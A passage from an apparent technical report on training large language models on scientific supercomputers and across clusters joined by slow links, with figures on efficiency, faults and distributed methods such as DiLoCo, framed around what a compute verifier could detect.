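The team also gave up some speed by training Apertus in BF16, whereas DeepSeek had trained V3 mostly in FP8. When the team switched the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Apertus to FP8 partway through training, training sped up by 26%. After another 300 billion tokens, the training error jumped, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued in BF16. In later work, some of the same researchers made FP8 training more stable by changing the order of operations within the model's layers.

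### Faults that engineers had to fix once

Early runs varied widely in speed even with identical settings. One cause was a fault in libfabric, an open-source library that connects Nvidia's communication software to the Slingshot network. Libfabric sent certain control requests in the default traffic class, where congestion delayed them, and the problem grew with the number of nodes. The center and its industry partners changed libfabric to use the right class, and the library has included the fix since version 2.2. Mismatched versions of libfabric and a related plugin caused further instability until the team settled on a tested combination.

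Another fault, a race condition in the Linux kernel, crashed whole nodes. A race condition is an error that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way, and calls from the GPU driver often triggered this one during long jobs. A Linux developer had published a fix in 2022, but the latest kernel that the center had validated for Alps did not include it. To avoid waiting for a new kernel, the engineers added their own version of the fix to Nvidia's driver.

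The GH200's shared memory also caused jobs to run out of memory unpredictably. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in spare memory, which on this chip could include GPU memory, and a defect prevented it from reliably moving them out when training needed the space. The center cleared these copies before each job and admitted a node only if at least 90% of its GPU memory was free. The copies still built up again during long runs, and the problem persisted until a later version of Nvidia's driver fixed it.

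Some faults hardly showed up in small tests. A defect in the Nvidia library that compiles GPU code at startup caused occasional crashes in jobs using a few nodes but stopped almost every large job from starting. The team built a software package with a newer version of the library and later moved to an official release that included the fix.

Anyone training on similar hardware can now install these fixes, so a second run on Alps or a machine like it should need much less of this work. A machine with a new chip or network would probably have new faults.

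### Limits that remain

Training speed also fluctuated because unrelated jobs on the machine slowed the shared file system. The team moved its 63 TB of training data to flash storage and kept checkpoints, which need capacity more than speed, on hard disks. This removed most of the variation, but some problems returned with the 8-billion-parameter model, which processes tokens and therefore reads data faster, even on fewer nodes.

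Supercomputer schedulers also limit how long a job can run. The center raised the limit to 48 hours for large jobs and gave them a dedicated queue with spare nodes. Each job queued its successor and saved a final checkpoint when it received a warning a few minutes before its time ran out. If a restart takes ten minutes, restarting every 48 hours takes up about 0.3% of the running time.

Hardware failures wasted more time. The team expected one every few hours and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes, so an average failure would lose about 12 minutes of work, plus the time to restart. If "a few hours" means two to five, Alps had one failure per 8,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours on 4,096 GPUs, while the Llama 3 cluster had one unplanned interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours.

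Competing demands for a supercomputer can slow a training run too. At times, other high-priority work occupied most of Alps, and the center guaranteed Apertus only a minimum rate of progress. A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses water from Lake Lugano.

An operator that prioritized a training run could remove many of these limits by reserving the storage, lifting the time limit and turning other users away. Changing the hardware would be much harder. Alps has 25 GB per second of network bandwidth per GPU and only four GPUs per node, which makes it less suited to mixture-of-experts models than to dense ones. At DeepSeek's training speed, V3's expert traffic would take about 11 seconds of each 19.9-second step on Alps, twice as long as on DeepSeek's own network. The traffic could still overlap with computation, but there would be much less room for delays.

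Raffi and colleagues tested such traffic on Alps and three other European supercomputers. They ran the communication patterns of several models, including a mixture-of-experts model, and replaced the computation with timed pauses. Jobs that combined data and pipeline parallelism, with or without tensor or expert parallelism, generally spent 30% to 50% of their time communicating. The true share is probably lower, because the pauses were based on the chips' theoretical speed. In one comparison on a single node, real training software took 2.5 times as long as the simulation.

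### How visible the work was

Nobody tried to keep Apertus secret, so accounts of its training show what traces such a run can leave. The team began preparing in 2024, and the main campaign took about eight months, with pretraining from March to early August 2025. The technical report credits 16 people with work on infrastructure and 12 with pretraining. Screens around the center's offices displayed the run's progress, and engineers from Nvidia and the supercomputer's maker, HPE, helped find faults. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* that publicly funded centers have fewer resources for such support than leading commercial ones.

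Before training, the Apertus team had to convert its text into tokens. This took only about 60 node-hours once the software was tuned, but the tuning and the conversion put so much load on Alps's shared storage that the file system was temporarily less available to other users.

The project's researchers used the center's 400-gigabit internet connection for large-scale web crawling, for example to check whether websites had opted out of AI training. Internet providers outside Switzerland's research network received so many requests that their systems flagged a possible denial-of-service attack. If the providers had blocked the center's addresses, other scientists would have lost access to services they needed. The center has since changed its procedures. Most of the training data came from ordinary downloads of existing archives, though, so a verifier could not expect every pretraining run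 to trigger such alerts.

Dozens of people inside the center, its suppliers and its user community could therefore have confirmed that a large training run was under way. That helps a verifier who can interview them or read the scheduler's records, but a government that makes a false declaration may also control those people and records. Smaller runs are harder to notice. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), pretraining Lucie, a French model with 7 billion parameters, took about three months but used only about 5% of the annual GPU-hours on one partition of the national supercomputer Jean Zay.

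### Newer machines for both science and AI

JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, has 23,536 GH200s, more than twice as many as Alps, with the same network bandwidth of 200 gigabits per second for each GPU. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) places JUPITER fifth in the world in November 2026. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) says JUPITER was nearing the end of its build-up phase, with about 5,200 of its 5,884 nodes available to that paper's project. If each GPU ran as fast as those in the Apertus run, the full machine could repeat that run's computation in about ten days.

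JUPITER's builders designed it for both science and AI. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) names the climate model ICON as one of the applications that drove the design. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* promotes the machine for training AI models and describes a program that gives startups access to it. A single job can also serve both uses. The atmospheric project just mentioned used JUPITER to train a large neural network, so an operator could truthfully declare the job as climate science although it was also AI training.

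The US Department of Energy is also adding machines with recent AI accelerators. Its new Lux system, which uses AMD's MI355X, entered the TOP500 list at number 14 in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Lux is the first of two machines AMD is developing in a $1 billion deal with the department.

A machine's TOP500 rank is a poor guide to how well it can train models, because the ranking uses a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic. Many simulations need that precision, but training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The table compares four European systems, using figures from Raffi and colleagues.

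| Machine | Accelerators | Network per accelerator | 64-bit benchmark (PFLOPs) | BF16 peak (PFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | 23,536 GH200 | 200 Gb/s | 1,000 | 23,300 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 10,752 GH200 | 200 Gb/s | 435 | 10,644 |
| LUMI (Finland) | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 200 Gb/s | 380 | 4,562 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 13,824 A100 | 100 Gb/s | 241 | 4,313 |

LUMI scores 87% as high as Alps on the benchmark but has only 43% of Alps's peak BF16 throughput. A verifier trying to identify scientific machines that could train large models would therefore learn more from the number and type of their accelerators than from their benchmark rank.

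## Supercomputers without Nvidia chips: Frontier, Aurora and Fugaku

The Apertus team had problems with Alps's network and drivers, but it could use AI software written for Nvidia's chips. Several of the largest scientific machines lack that advantage. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has AMD GPUs. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has Intel GPUs. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses AMD chips that combine a processor with a GPU. Japan's Fugaku has no GPUs.

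### Slower chips on a comparable network

Each GPU in Frontier and Aurora has two halves that software treats as separate devices. Intel calls each half a tile. Many papers call each half a GPU, so a verifier comparing published counts could be wrong by a factor of two. In this section, "GPU" means the whole chip.

*Towards Exascale Fully Relativistic Pseudopotential Density Functional Theory Calculations* (Kodali, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2026) reports network bandwidth of 1.6 terabits per second for each six-GPU node on Aurora and 800 gigabits per second for each four-GPU node on Frontier. The table compares these figures with those of AI clusters. Its last column divides bandwidth by peak arithmetic speed.

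| System | Accelerator | Peak BF16 (trillion operations/s) | Network per accelerator | GB/s per 1,000 trillion operations/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Intel Max 1550 | 458 | 267 Gb/s | 73 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 383 | 200 Gb/s | 65 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 981 | 200 Gb/s | 25 |
| Llama 3 cluster | Nvidia H100 | 989 | 400 Gb/s | 51 |
| Standard GB200 rack | Nvidia GB200 | 2,500 | 400 Gb/s | 20 |

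*Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) calls Frontier's bandwidth "relatively limited compared to AI-oriented machines", which is true per GPU. However, Frontier and Aurora have more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the Llama 3 cluster had. If Aurora trained DeepSeek-V3 at 30% MFU, with each token's experts on at most four nodes, each GPU would process about 620 tokens per second and send 5.4 GB of expert traffic per second. That is a sixth of what each GPU's share of the network can carry. DeepSeek's H800s, which are faster, used about a quarter of their share.

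Aurora's rated bandwidth is hard to reach, though, because its network cards connect to the CPUs rather than the GPUs. In tests reported in *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025), four cards together delivered 94.7 GB per second from CPU memory but only 35.9 GB per second from GPU memory. Links inside Aurora and Frontier nodes are also slow. Two Aurora GPU tiles exchange data at up to 28 GB per second in each direction, and most pairs of half-GPUs in a Frontier node do so at 50 GB per second, while an H100 has 450 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth. This slows tensor parallelism, so developers have to rely more on pipeline parallelism.

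### 64-bit arithmetic

A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, while a BF16 number holds two or three. Many simulations need the extra digits because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Training tolerates much larger errors, so circuits for 64-bit arithmetic are almost useless for it.

Circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up a lot of space because the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 53 for a 64-bit number and 8 for BF16. One 64-bit multiplier therefore needs about as much area as forty BF16 multipliers. Intel gave Aurora's GPU twice the usual number of 64-bit units in each vector engine. Allen and colleagues measured 29 trillion 64-bit operations per second on this GPU, compared with about 420 trillion in 16-bit formats.

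Aurora's buyers also paid for other hardware that training hardly needs. Each node has two large CPUs with their own high-bandwidth memory, which draw about 700 of the node's 3,800 watts. The main storage system has a peak speed of 31 TB per second, enough to save the 8 TB checkpoint of the 671-billion-parameter example in under a second. These extras make Aurora an expensive way to train a model, but they don't prevent training or increase the efficiency penalty.

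Scientists are starting to need less 64-bit hardware. Simulations of electrons in magnetic materials have traditionally relied on 64-bit arithmetic, but Kodali and colleagues moved the most repetitive calculations to lower precision and compressed the data sent between nodes. They kept 64-bit arithmetic for the steps that control the final accuracy. On 256 Aurora nodes, this halved the running time with almost no change in the computed energy. If more fields follow, an operator could truthfully declare a cluster of ordinary AI chips to be a scientific machine, and a verifier could not distinguish scientific machines from AI clusters by checking for 64-bit hardware.

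### The Mula models on Aurora

Vooturi and colleagues at Intel pretrained a family of language models called Mula on Aurora. They used 3,072 tiles (1,536 GPUs) to train two small models on 4 trillion tokens each: a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion are active. Each run took about 3.1 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,200 of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B.

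The mixture-of-experts model averaged 67.0% on nine standard benchmarks after one pass through its training data. OLMoE, a model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 68.5% after 1.3 passes through the same data. The similar scores suggest that the new software trained the model properly, since software errors can make a model learn badly without stopping the run.

The team also trained models with 20, 100 and 220 billion parameters, but only on 100 billion tokens each. The largest had 10 billion active parameters and took about 6 × 10²¹ operations to train, fewer than the small models. These runs show that Aurora can hold and train a large mixture-of-experts model, but not that it can sustain such a run for months.

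Vooturi and colleagues scaled the largest model from 384 to 12,288 tiles, about a tenth of the machine, and report a scaling efficiency of around 90%. Scaling efficiency is the speed per tile in the large run divided by the speed per tile in the small one. Unlike MFU, it doesn't measure how well the small run used its chips. A scaling efficiency of 90% could mean that MFU fell from 40% to 36%, or from 10% to 9%. The paper doesn't give the underlying speeds, so readers can't estimate MFU from its data.

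The test was also easier than Meta's and the Apertus team's because the batch grew with the number of replicas, whereas theirs stayed the same size. Each replica occupied 96 tiles, and the Intel team went from 4 replicas to 128. Most of the drop in efficiency on Aurora had occurred by about 1,500 tiles, and efficiency then stayed level. The pattern was the same when the team forced every expert to receive the same number of tokens, so uneven use of the experts was not the main cause.

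### Aurora's MFU on a weather model

A weather model provides better evidence of Aurora's speed. In *AERIS*, Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to forecast the weather from four decades of records. Their 40-billion-parameter model ran on 10,080 nodes, 95% of the machine, at 10.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, counting the time spent loading data and combining gradients. Its MFU was 38.4%, close to Llama 3's. At that speed, Aurora could perform all the operations in Llama 3 405B's training in 43 days, not counting interruptions.

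A language model might run less efficiently. Each weather map has about a million pixels, and the model treats each pixel as a token, so a batch of 1,960 maps contains about 2 billion tokens, over thirty times as many as DeepSeek-V3's largest batch. When Hatanpää and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter model with only 260 maps per batch, MFU fell to 24%. Their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 21.6%.

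If a large language model achieved an MFU in this range, Aurora's efficiency penalty would be between 1 and 2, assuming 90% goodput. The goodput assumption is reasonable but untested for a long run. Allen and colleagues report that Aurora fails about as often as recent large AI training systems.

More recent work on Aurora adds little about language models. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that training for an engineering and space-monitoring system scaled almost in proportion to the number of nodes past 1,000 nodes and ran on 8,000. But that system uses many specialized models rather than one large language model.

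A verifier can also use benchmarks to make a first estimate of the upper limit on training speed. On the 64-bit test behind the TOP500 list, Aurora reached 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. On HPL-MxP, a version that runs mostly in lower precision, it reached 11.6 × 10¹⁸, only slightly above the weather model's speed. For a machine like Aurora, HPL-MxP is therefore a much better guide to that limit.

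### The trillion-parameter study on Frontier

*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) provided the first detailed evidence on Frontier, from tests of dense models of three sizes. The percentages are the measured speed as a share of the advertised peak of half an MI250X, 191.5 trillion operations per second.

| Parameters | Speed per half-GPU (trillion operations/s) | Share of peak | Largest scaling test |
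|---|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 73.5 | 38.4% | none reported |
| 175 billion | 69.2 | 36.1% | 1,024 half-GPUs |
| 1 trillion | 61.2 | 32.0% | 3,072 half-GPUs |

The team ran the trillion-parameter model for only ten steps to measure its speed and did not try to train it fully. Speed per half-GPU stayed constant as the job grew from 1,024 to 3,072 half-GPUs and the batch size grew in proportion. When the batch size was fixed, speed per half-GPU fell by 13%.

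The largest test used only about 4% of Frontier. One replica used 512 half-GPUs and processed 1,600 sequences per step, or 3.3 million tokens at the paper's sequence length of 2,048. The whole machine could run 154 such replicas, for a combined batch of about 500 million tokens, eight times DeepSeek-V3's largest. Dash and colleagues expected overly large batches to be a major obstacle to training one model on much of Frontier. A developer could use smaller batches, but the pipelines would spend more time idle.

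### Newer measurements on Frontier

*Democratizing AI* (2025) scaled training much further, to 32,768 half-GPUs. It also ran the same training software, AxoNN, on Perlmutter, in California, and Alps, two Nvidia machines with the same type of network card. The table shows results for a 40-billion-parameter model on 4,096 devices, counting each half of an MI250X as one device.

| Machine | Device | Best matrix-multiplication speed, share of advertised peak | Training speed, share of advertised peak | Training speed, share of best matrix speed |
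|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | Nvidia A100 | 90% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Frontier | half an MI250X | 65% | 37.6% | 57.9% |
| Alps | Nvidia GH200 | 82% | 27.0% | 33.0% |

Frontier reached a smaller share of its advertised peak than Perlmutter because its AMD chips could not reach that peak even on a single large matrix multiplication. Relative to the speed its chips could reach, Frontier did slightly better than Perlmutter. The GH200 is much faster than the other two chips but has a similar network, which probably explains part of its low score. On this evidence, a machine without Nvidia chips can train as efficiently as one with them, but its advertised peak can overstate the speed it can reach.

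These percentages are higher than MFU because AxoNN recomputes activations and the paper appears to count the repeated work. The paper predicts that training an 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 25.5 days on 8,192 half-GPUs, which implies an MFU of 28%, compared with the reported 36% of peak. On 32,768 half-GPUs, the reported share falls to 22%, or about 17% after the same correction. Dash and colleagues also recomputed activations, so their results may need a similar correction, although they write that the two ways of counting agree closely.

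A purpose-built cluster of MI250Xs would have the same trouble reaching its advertised peak. Lowering the 40% reference MFU in proportion gives about 32%. Relative to that, Frontier's efficiency penalty is about 1.15 on 8,192 half-GPUs and 1.9 on 32,768, if goodput is equal. Training Llama 3 405B on the whole machine at an MFU between 17% and 28% would take roughly three and a half to six months without interruptions.

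### The cost of unfamiliar software

Most training software is written for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA. To run Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used training framework, on Frontier, Dash and colleagues used a conversion tool to translate its CUDA code into AMD's equivalent. Some components are normally compiled when training starts, but this failed on AMD's platform, so the team compiled them beforehand. They also worked with AMD to get AMD-compatible versions of essential Nvidia libraries, and adapted FlashAttention, a faster method of computing attention, which raised training speed by up to 30%.

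Software that runs correctly can still be very slow. In a 320-billion-parameter model on Frontier, one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of peak, while the others reached 55%, because of the order in which AMD's library read the matrices. The AxoNN developers made their software try three orders during the first training step and keep the fastest, which cut computing time per step from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. In the other models they examined, this saved only a few percent.

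On Aurora, Vooturi and colleagues wrote their own training library, Optimus. Its code for expert layers groups many small matrix multiplications into one operation, and its optimizer avoids storing duplicate records when several tiles share the experts. Together, these changes made training 1.71 times as fast for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.51 times as fast for the largest. The baseline was a basic public implementation, so the gain over well-tuned software would be smaller.

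They sent every token to all 12 tiles in the node because Intel's immature communication library took longer to send each token only to the tiles with its chosen experts. This can waste bandwidth, since about half of the copies would be unnecessary if the model chose experts at random.

Optimus also handles failures. The operator starts each job with spare nodes, and when a node fails, the software restarts the job with a spare in its place. Sometimes a faulty node keeps running but produces invalid numbers, which could ruin the model, so the software checks every tile's results and removes such nodes too. It keeps two alternating checkpoints in case a failure interrupts a save. When a job starts, one replica reads the model from storage and sends it to the others over the network, because the file system could hang if thousands of tiles read the model at once.

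This work takes skilled engineers and time. Argonne gave 19 early projects access to test hardware and unfinished software for six years before Aurora opened to general users in January 2025. Most of those projects were simulations or data analysis. A team starting now would have a much easier task, since PyTorch, the standard framework for AI research, supports Aurora's GPUs directly. But code doesn't always transfer well between machines. Hatanpää and colleagues overlapped communication with computation on Aurora, but the same method caused hangs and deadlocks on other systems. Their test on the Finnish machine LUMI, which has the same GPUs as Frontier, still reached an MFU of 34.8%.

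### El Capitan

El Capitan, which is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, is a more capable training machine than Frontier or Aurora. It has 44,544 MI300A chips, each with 128 GB of memory, and a combined BF16 peak of about 43.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That matches the peak of about 44,000 H100s, more than two and a half times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. At an MFU of 25% to 35%, El Capitan could repeat that run's computation in four to six weeks. Like Alps, it has little network bandwidth for its arithmetic speed, so mixture-of-experts models would be harder to train efficiently than on slower chips.

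The software is also less of an obstacle than it was for Frontier in 2023, because AI companies use a close relative of El Capitan's chip. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes the pretraining of ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model, on AMD's MI300X GPUs with AMD networking. The model performs about as well as Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, two open models from Alibaba and Google. The paper calls AMD's software mature enough for competitive large-scale pretraining. AMD is one of the three companies behind the paper and has an interest in that conclusion, but the model is good evidence that the software works. However, ZAYA1 is far smaller than a frontier model and was trained on a different network from El Capitan's.

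### Fugaku

Fugaku has no accelerators. Each of its 158,976 nodes has one 48-core Fujitsu processor and 32 GB of memory. Its peak speed in the 16-bit format FP16 is about 2.15 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which equals about 2,200 H100s and is close to the peak of the 2,048-GPU cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Fugaku's processors do not support BF16, and FP16 can make training unstable because it covers a narrower range of values. Training in 32-bit arithmetic would avoid the problem but halve the peak speed.

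In May 2024, a group of Japanese institutions including Tokyo Institute of Technology, RIKEN and Fujitsu released Fugaku-LLM, a 13-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, 9% of the machine. They had to adapt Megatron-DeepSpeed to Fugaku and speed up the libraries for matrix multiplication and communication. The training took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,300 of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B.

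At an optimistic 30% MFU, all of Fugaku would take almost two years to perform Llama 3 405B's training operations in FP16, and almost four in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 needed about a twelfth as much computation, so Fugaku would take two to four months to perform its training operations at the same MFU. A verifier could therefore treat Fugaku as too slow for a frontier run but still of some use for training large models.

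## Training across clusters joined by slow links

A cluster that is too small or too slow for a frontier run could still contribute to one if several clusters shared the work. Data parallelism could divide the work among them, but the replicas would have to exchange gradients in every step. In the 671-billion-parameter example, each replica sends 2.7 TB per step. Sending that over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take 36 minutes, while the computation for the step takes 10 seconds.

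To cope with slow links, researchers have developed low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators work separately and combine their results only occasionally. From what they have disclosed, the large AI companies have instead kept the usual training method and laid very fast fiber between their sites.

### How DiLoCo works

Most recent work builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Training proceeds in rounds:

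1. Every group of accelerators starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains its own replica for H steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW as usual, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is its outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting weights, and every group begins the next round with the result.

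With k groups, starting weights θ and final weights θᵢ in group i, the average is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update into later rounds. Simply averaging the groups' weights worked worse.

An outer gradient has one value per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, so each exchange involves as much data as before. But the groups exchange them only once every H steps, which cuts the traffic by a factor of H. Douillard and colleagues mostly used H = 500.

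*DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models* tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight groups that each processed a full-sized batch. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. A conventional run with the same total batch reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as much. Another conventional run processed the same amount of data in small batches, one after another, and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore did at least as well as ordinary large-batch training, though it also gets less out of each token when batches are very large.

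That weakness limits how many groups are worth having. With the number of steps fixed, 64 groups used eight times as much computation as eight groups but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Raising H, the number of steps between exchanges, from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9%. None of these models had more than 400 million parameters.

### Streaming DiLoCo and compression

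In the original method, all the traffic comes in one burst at the end of each round, and every group waits for it to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them at different times. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges, but the groups send small amounts of data often instead of everything at once. For a model with 24 layers and three layers per fragment, this cuts peak bandwidth by a factor of eight. The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. They compress each value to 4 bits before sending it and add up the received values in 32 bits.

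With H = 100, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way on 250 billion tokens reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.45, the same as a conventional run. The groups exchanged 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB, a 400-fold reduction. Over a 1-gigabit link, the run would take 8.75 hours, about 1.3 times as long as with unlimited bandwidth, while the conventional run would take 1,097 hours.

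Douillard and colleagues found that delaying the merge by up to 10 steps raised loss by less than 0.2%, and they recommend a delay of no more than 5 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with the delay but without the fragments, training became unstable and failed after 500 to 900 steps. This suggests that the fragments help keep training stable as well as spread out network traffic.

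Larger models don't necessarily need faster links. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept the accelerators computing 95% of the time with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while conventional training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The larger models have more data to send, but their steps also take longer, which leaves more time to send it.

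### What each group has to hold

DiLoCo divides the data between groups, but each group trains the whole model, so it normally needs enough memory for a full training state and links fast enough for all the tensor, pipeline and expert traffic inside a replica. For the 671-billion-parameter example, the state is 10.7 TB, which takes one GB200 rack or seventeen eight-GPU H100 servers. The 6-trillion-parameter model discussed earlier would need eight racks per group. Groups can't save memory by sharing one set of optimizer records, as ordinary replicas can, because sharing requires an exchange between groups in every step.

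The outer optimizer stores two more values per parameter, the weight from the start of the round and the momentum. Douillard and colleagues calculate that this raises the memory needed for weights and optimizer state by two-thirds. Most of the extra data can stay in the host computer's memory, because Streaming DiLoCo needs the values for only one fragment of the model at a time. For a 100-billion-parameter model, accelerator memory use rises by about 2%.

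DiLoCo can join well-connected racks or whole clusters. It doesn't help a fleet of small servers on a low-bandwidth network if no well-connected group of them can hold the model.

The bandwidth a group needs depends on the size of the model and the time between exchanges, regardless of how many accelerators the group contains. If ten clusters of 10,000 GB200s each trained the 671-billion-parameter model together, a step at the batch limit would take about 2.3 seconds. In a conventional run, each cluster would have to send 2.4 TB in that time, or more than 8 terabits per second. Exchanging 4-bit values every 100 steps (H = 100) would reduce the average to about 21 gigabits per second, which is less than the outward bandwidth of a single GPU in a standard GB200 rack.

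### Runs over the internet

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration of training over slow links outside the laboratory. The company Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. They used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, on three continents. The links between servers ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The servers exchanged 8-bit outer gradients every 100 steps, after about 38 minutes of computing.

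| Location of servers | Typical time per exchange | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange (baseline) | none | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 s | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 s | 36.0% |

Communication thus raised the accelerator-hours needed by about 5% within the United States and 20% across three continents. The servers stood idle during each exchange, so overlapping it with computation might have recovered most of the lost time. The run also lost time when a server joined, because the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. When four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team went back to a checkpoint.

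Jaghouar and colleagues did not train the same model conventionally for comparison. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%. Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than both on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model performed respectably for its budget, but differences in data make it impossible to tell how much, if at all, DiLoCo reduced its quality. Prime Intellect later turned to distributed reinforcement learning, with the 32-billion-parameter *INTELLECT-2* (2025).

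*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could take part. Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of memory, enough to hold the model's 1.15 TB training state and leave some room for activations.

The participants exchanged results every 30 steps, more often than in INTELLECT-1, but compressed them much further. From each block of 4,096 values, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It recorded what it left out and added most of that to the next round's values. This reduced the data by a factor of 146 compared with sending every value in 32 bits, so an upload for the whole model was about 2 GB. At 40% MFU, eight B200s would need roughly ten minutes to compute a round, so uploads would average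 about 25 megabits per second. Downloads were larger because each participant fetched the results of all the others selected for that round.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.5% for LLM360 K2 and 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, two conventionally trained models of similar size. On HellaSwag, Covenant scored 80.6%, K2 82.9% and LLaMA-2 84.3%. K2 and LLaMA-2 trained on more tokens, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant's data included a final stage of higher-quality text and instructions. The results are good evidence that heavy compression doesn't ruin a 72-billion-parameter model, but with these differences between the models, they can't show whether it causes a loss of a few percent.

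Lidin and colleagues also tested a model from Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter distributed run that used a different method, compressing the data exchanged at every step. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the model scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing. The method may not be the cause, since the training data also differed.

All three runs were small by frontier standards. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) compares INTELLECT-1's resources with the 16,000 H100s Meta used for Llama 3 405B. The table compares training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

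| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Llama 3 405B used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 630 times as many |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 130 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 80 times as many |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. Training Grok 4, which Epoch AI described in 2025 as the largest training run to date, took about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B.

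### Google's tests against conventional training

Google has published the closest comparisons of quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require all groups to exchange data at the same time. Each group sends fragments to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors and combines whatever has arrived. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more tokens, and a group that fails only misses some updates.

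The Google team trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters both conventionally and using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 67.8% without it. On image benchmarks, it averaged 55.3% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 56.2% without it. Results were also similar for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. These models used at most 233 billion tokens, but a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens did slightly better with Decoupled DiLoCo.

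Quality also appears to hold up as models grow. The Streaming DiLoCo experiments covered models from 35 million to 4 billion parameters. With H = 100, loss was slightly worse than with conventional training for small models, but it fell faster as model size increased. The Google team saw similarly predictable improvement and notes that this agrees with an earlier scaling study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Extrapolating from 9 billion parameters to hundreds of billions is still a large step.

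Compressing each transmitted value from 16 bits to 4 raised loss by 0.09%, but compressing it to 2 bits raised loss by 32%. Covenant-72B was trained successfully with 2 bits per value, probably because its participants kept track of what the compression left out and sent it later.

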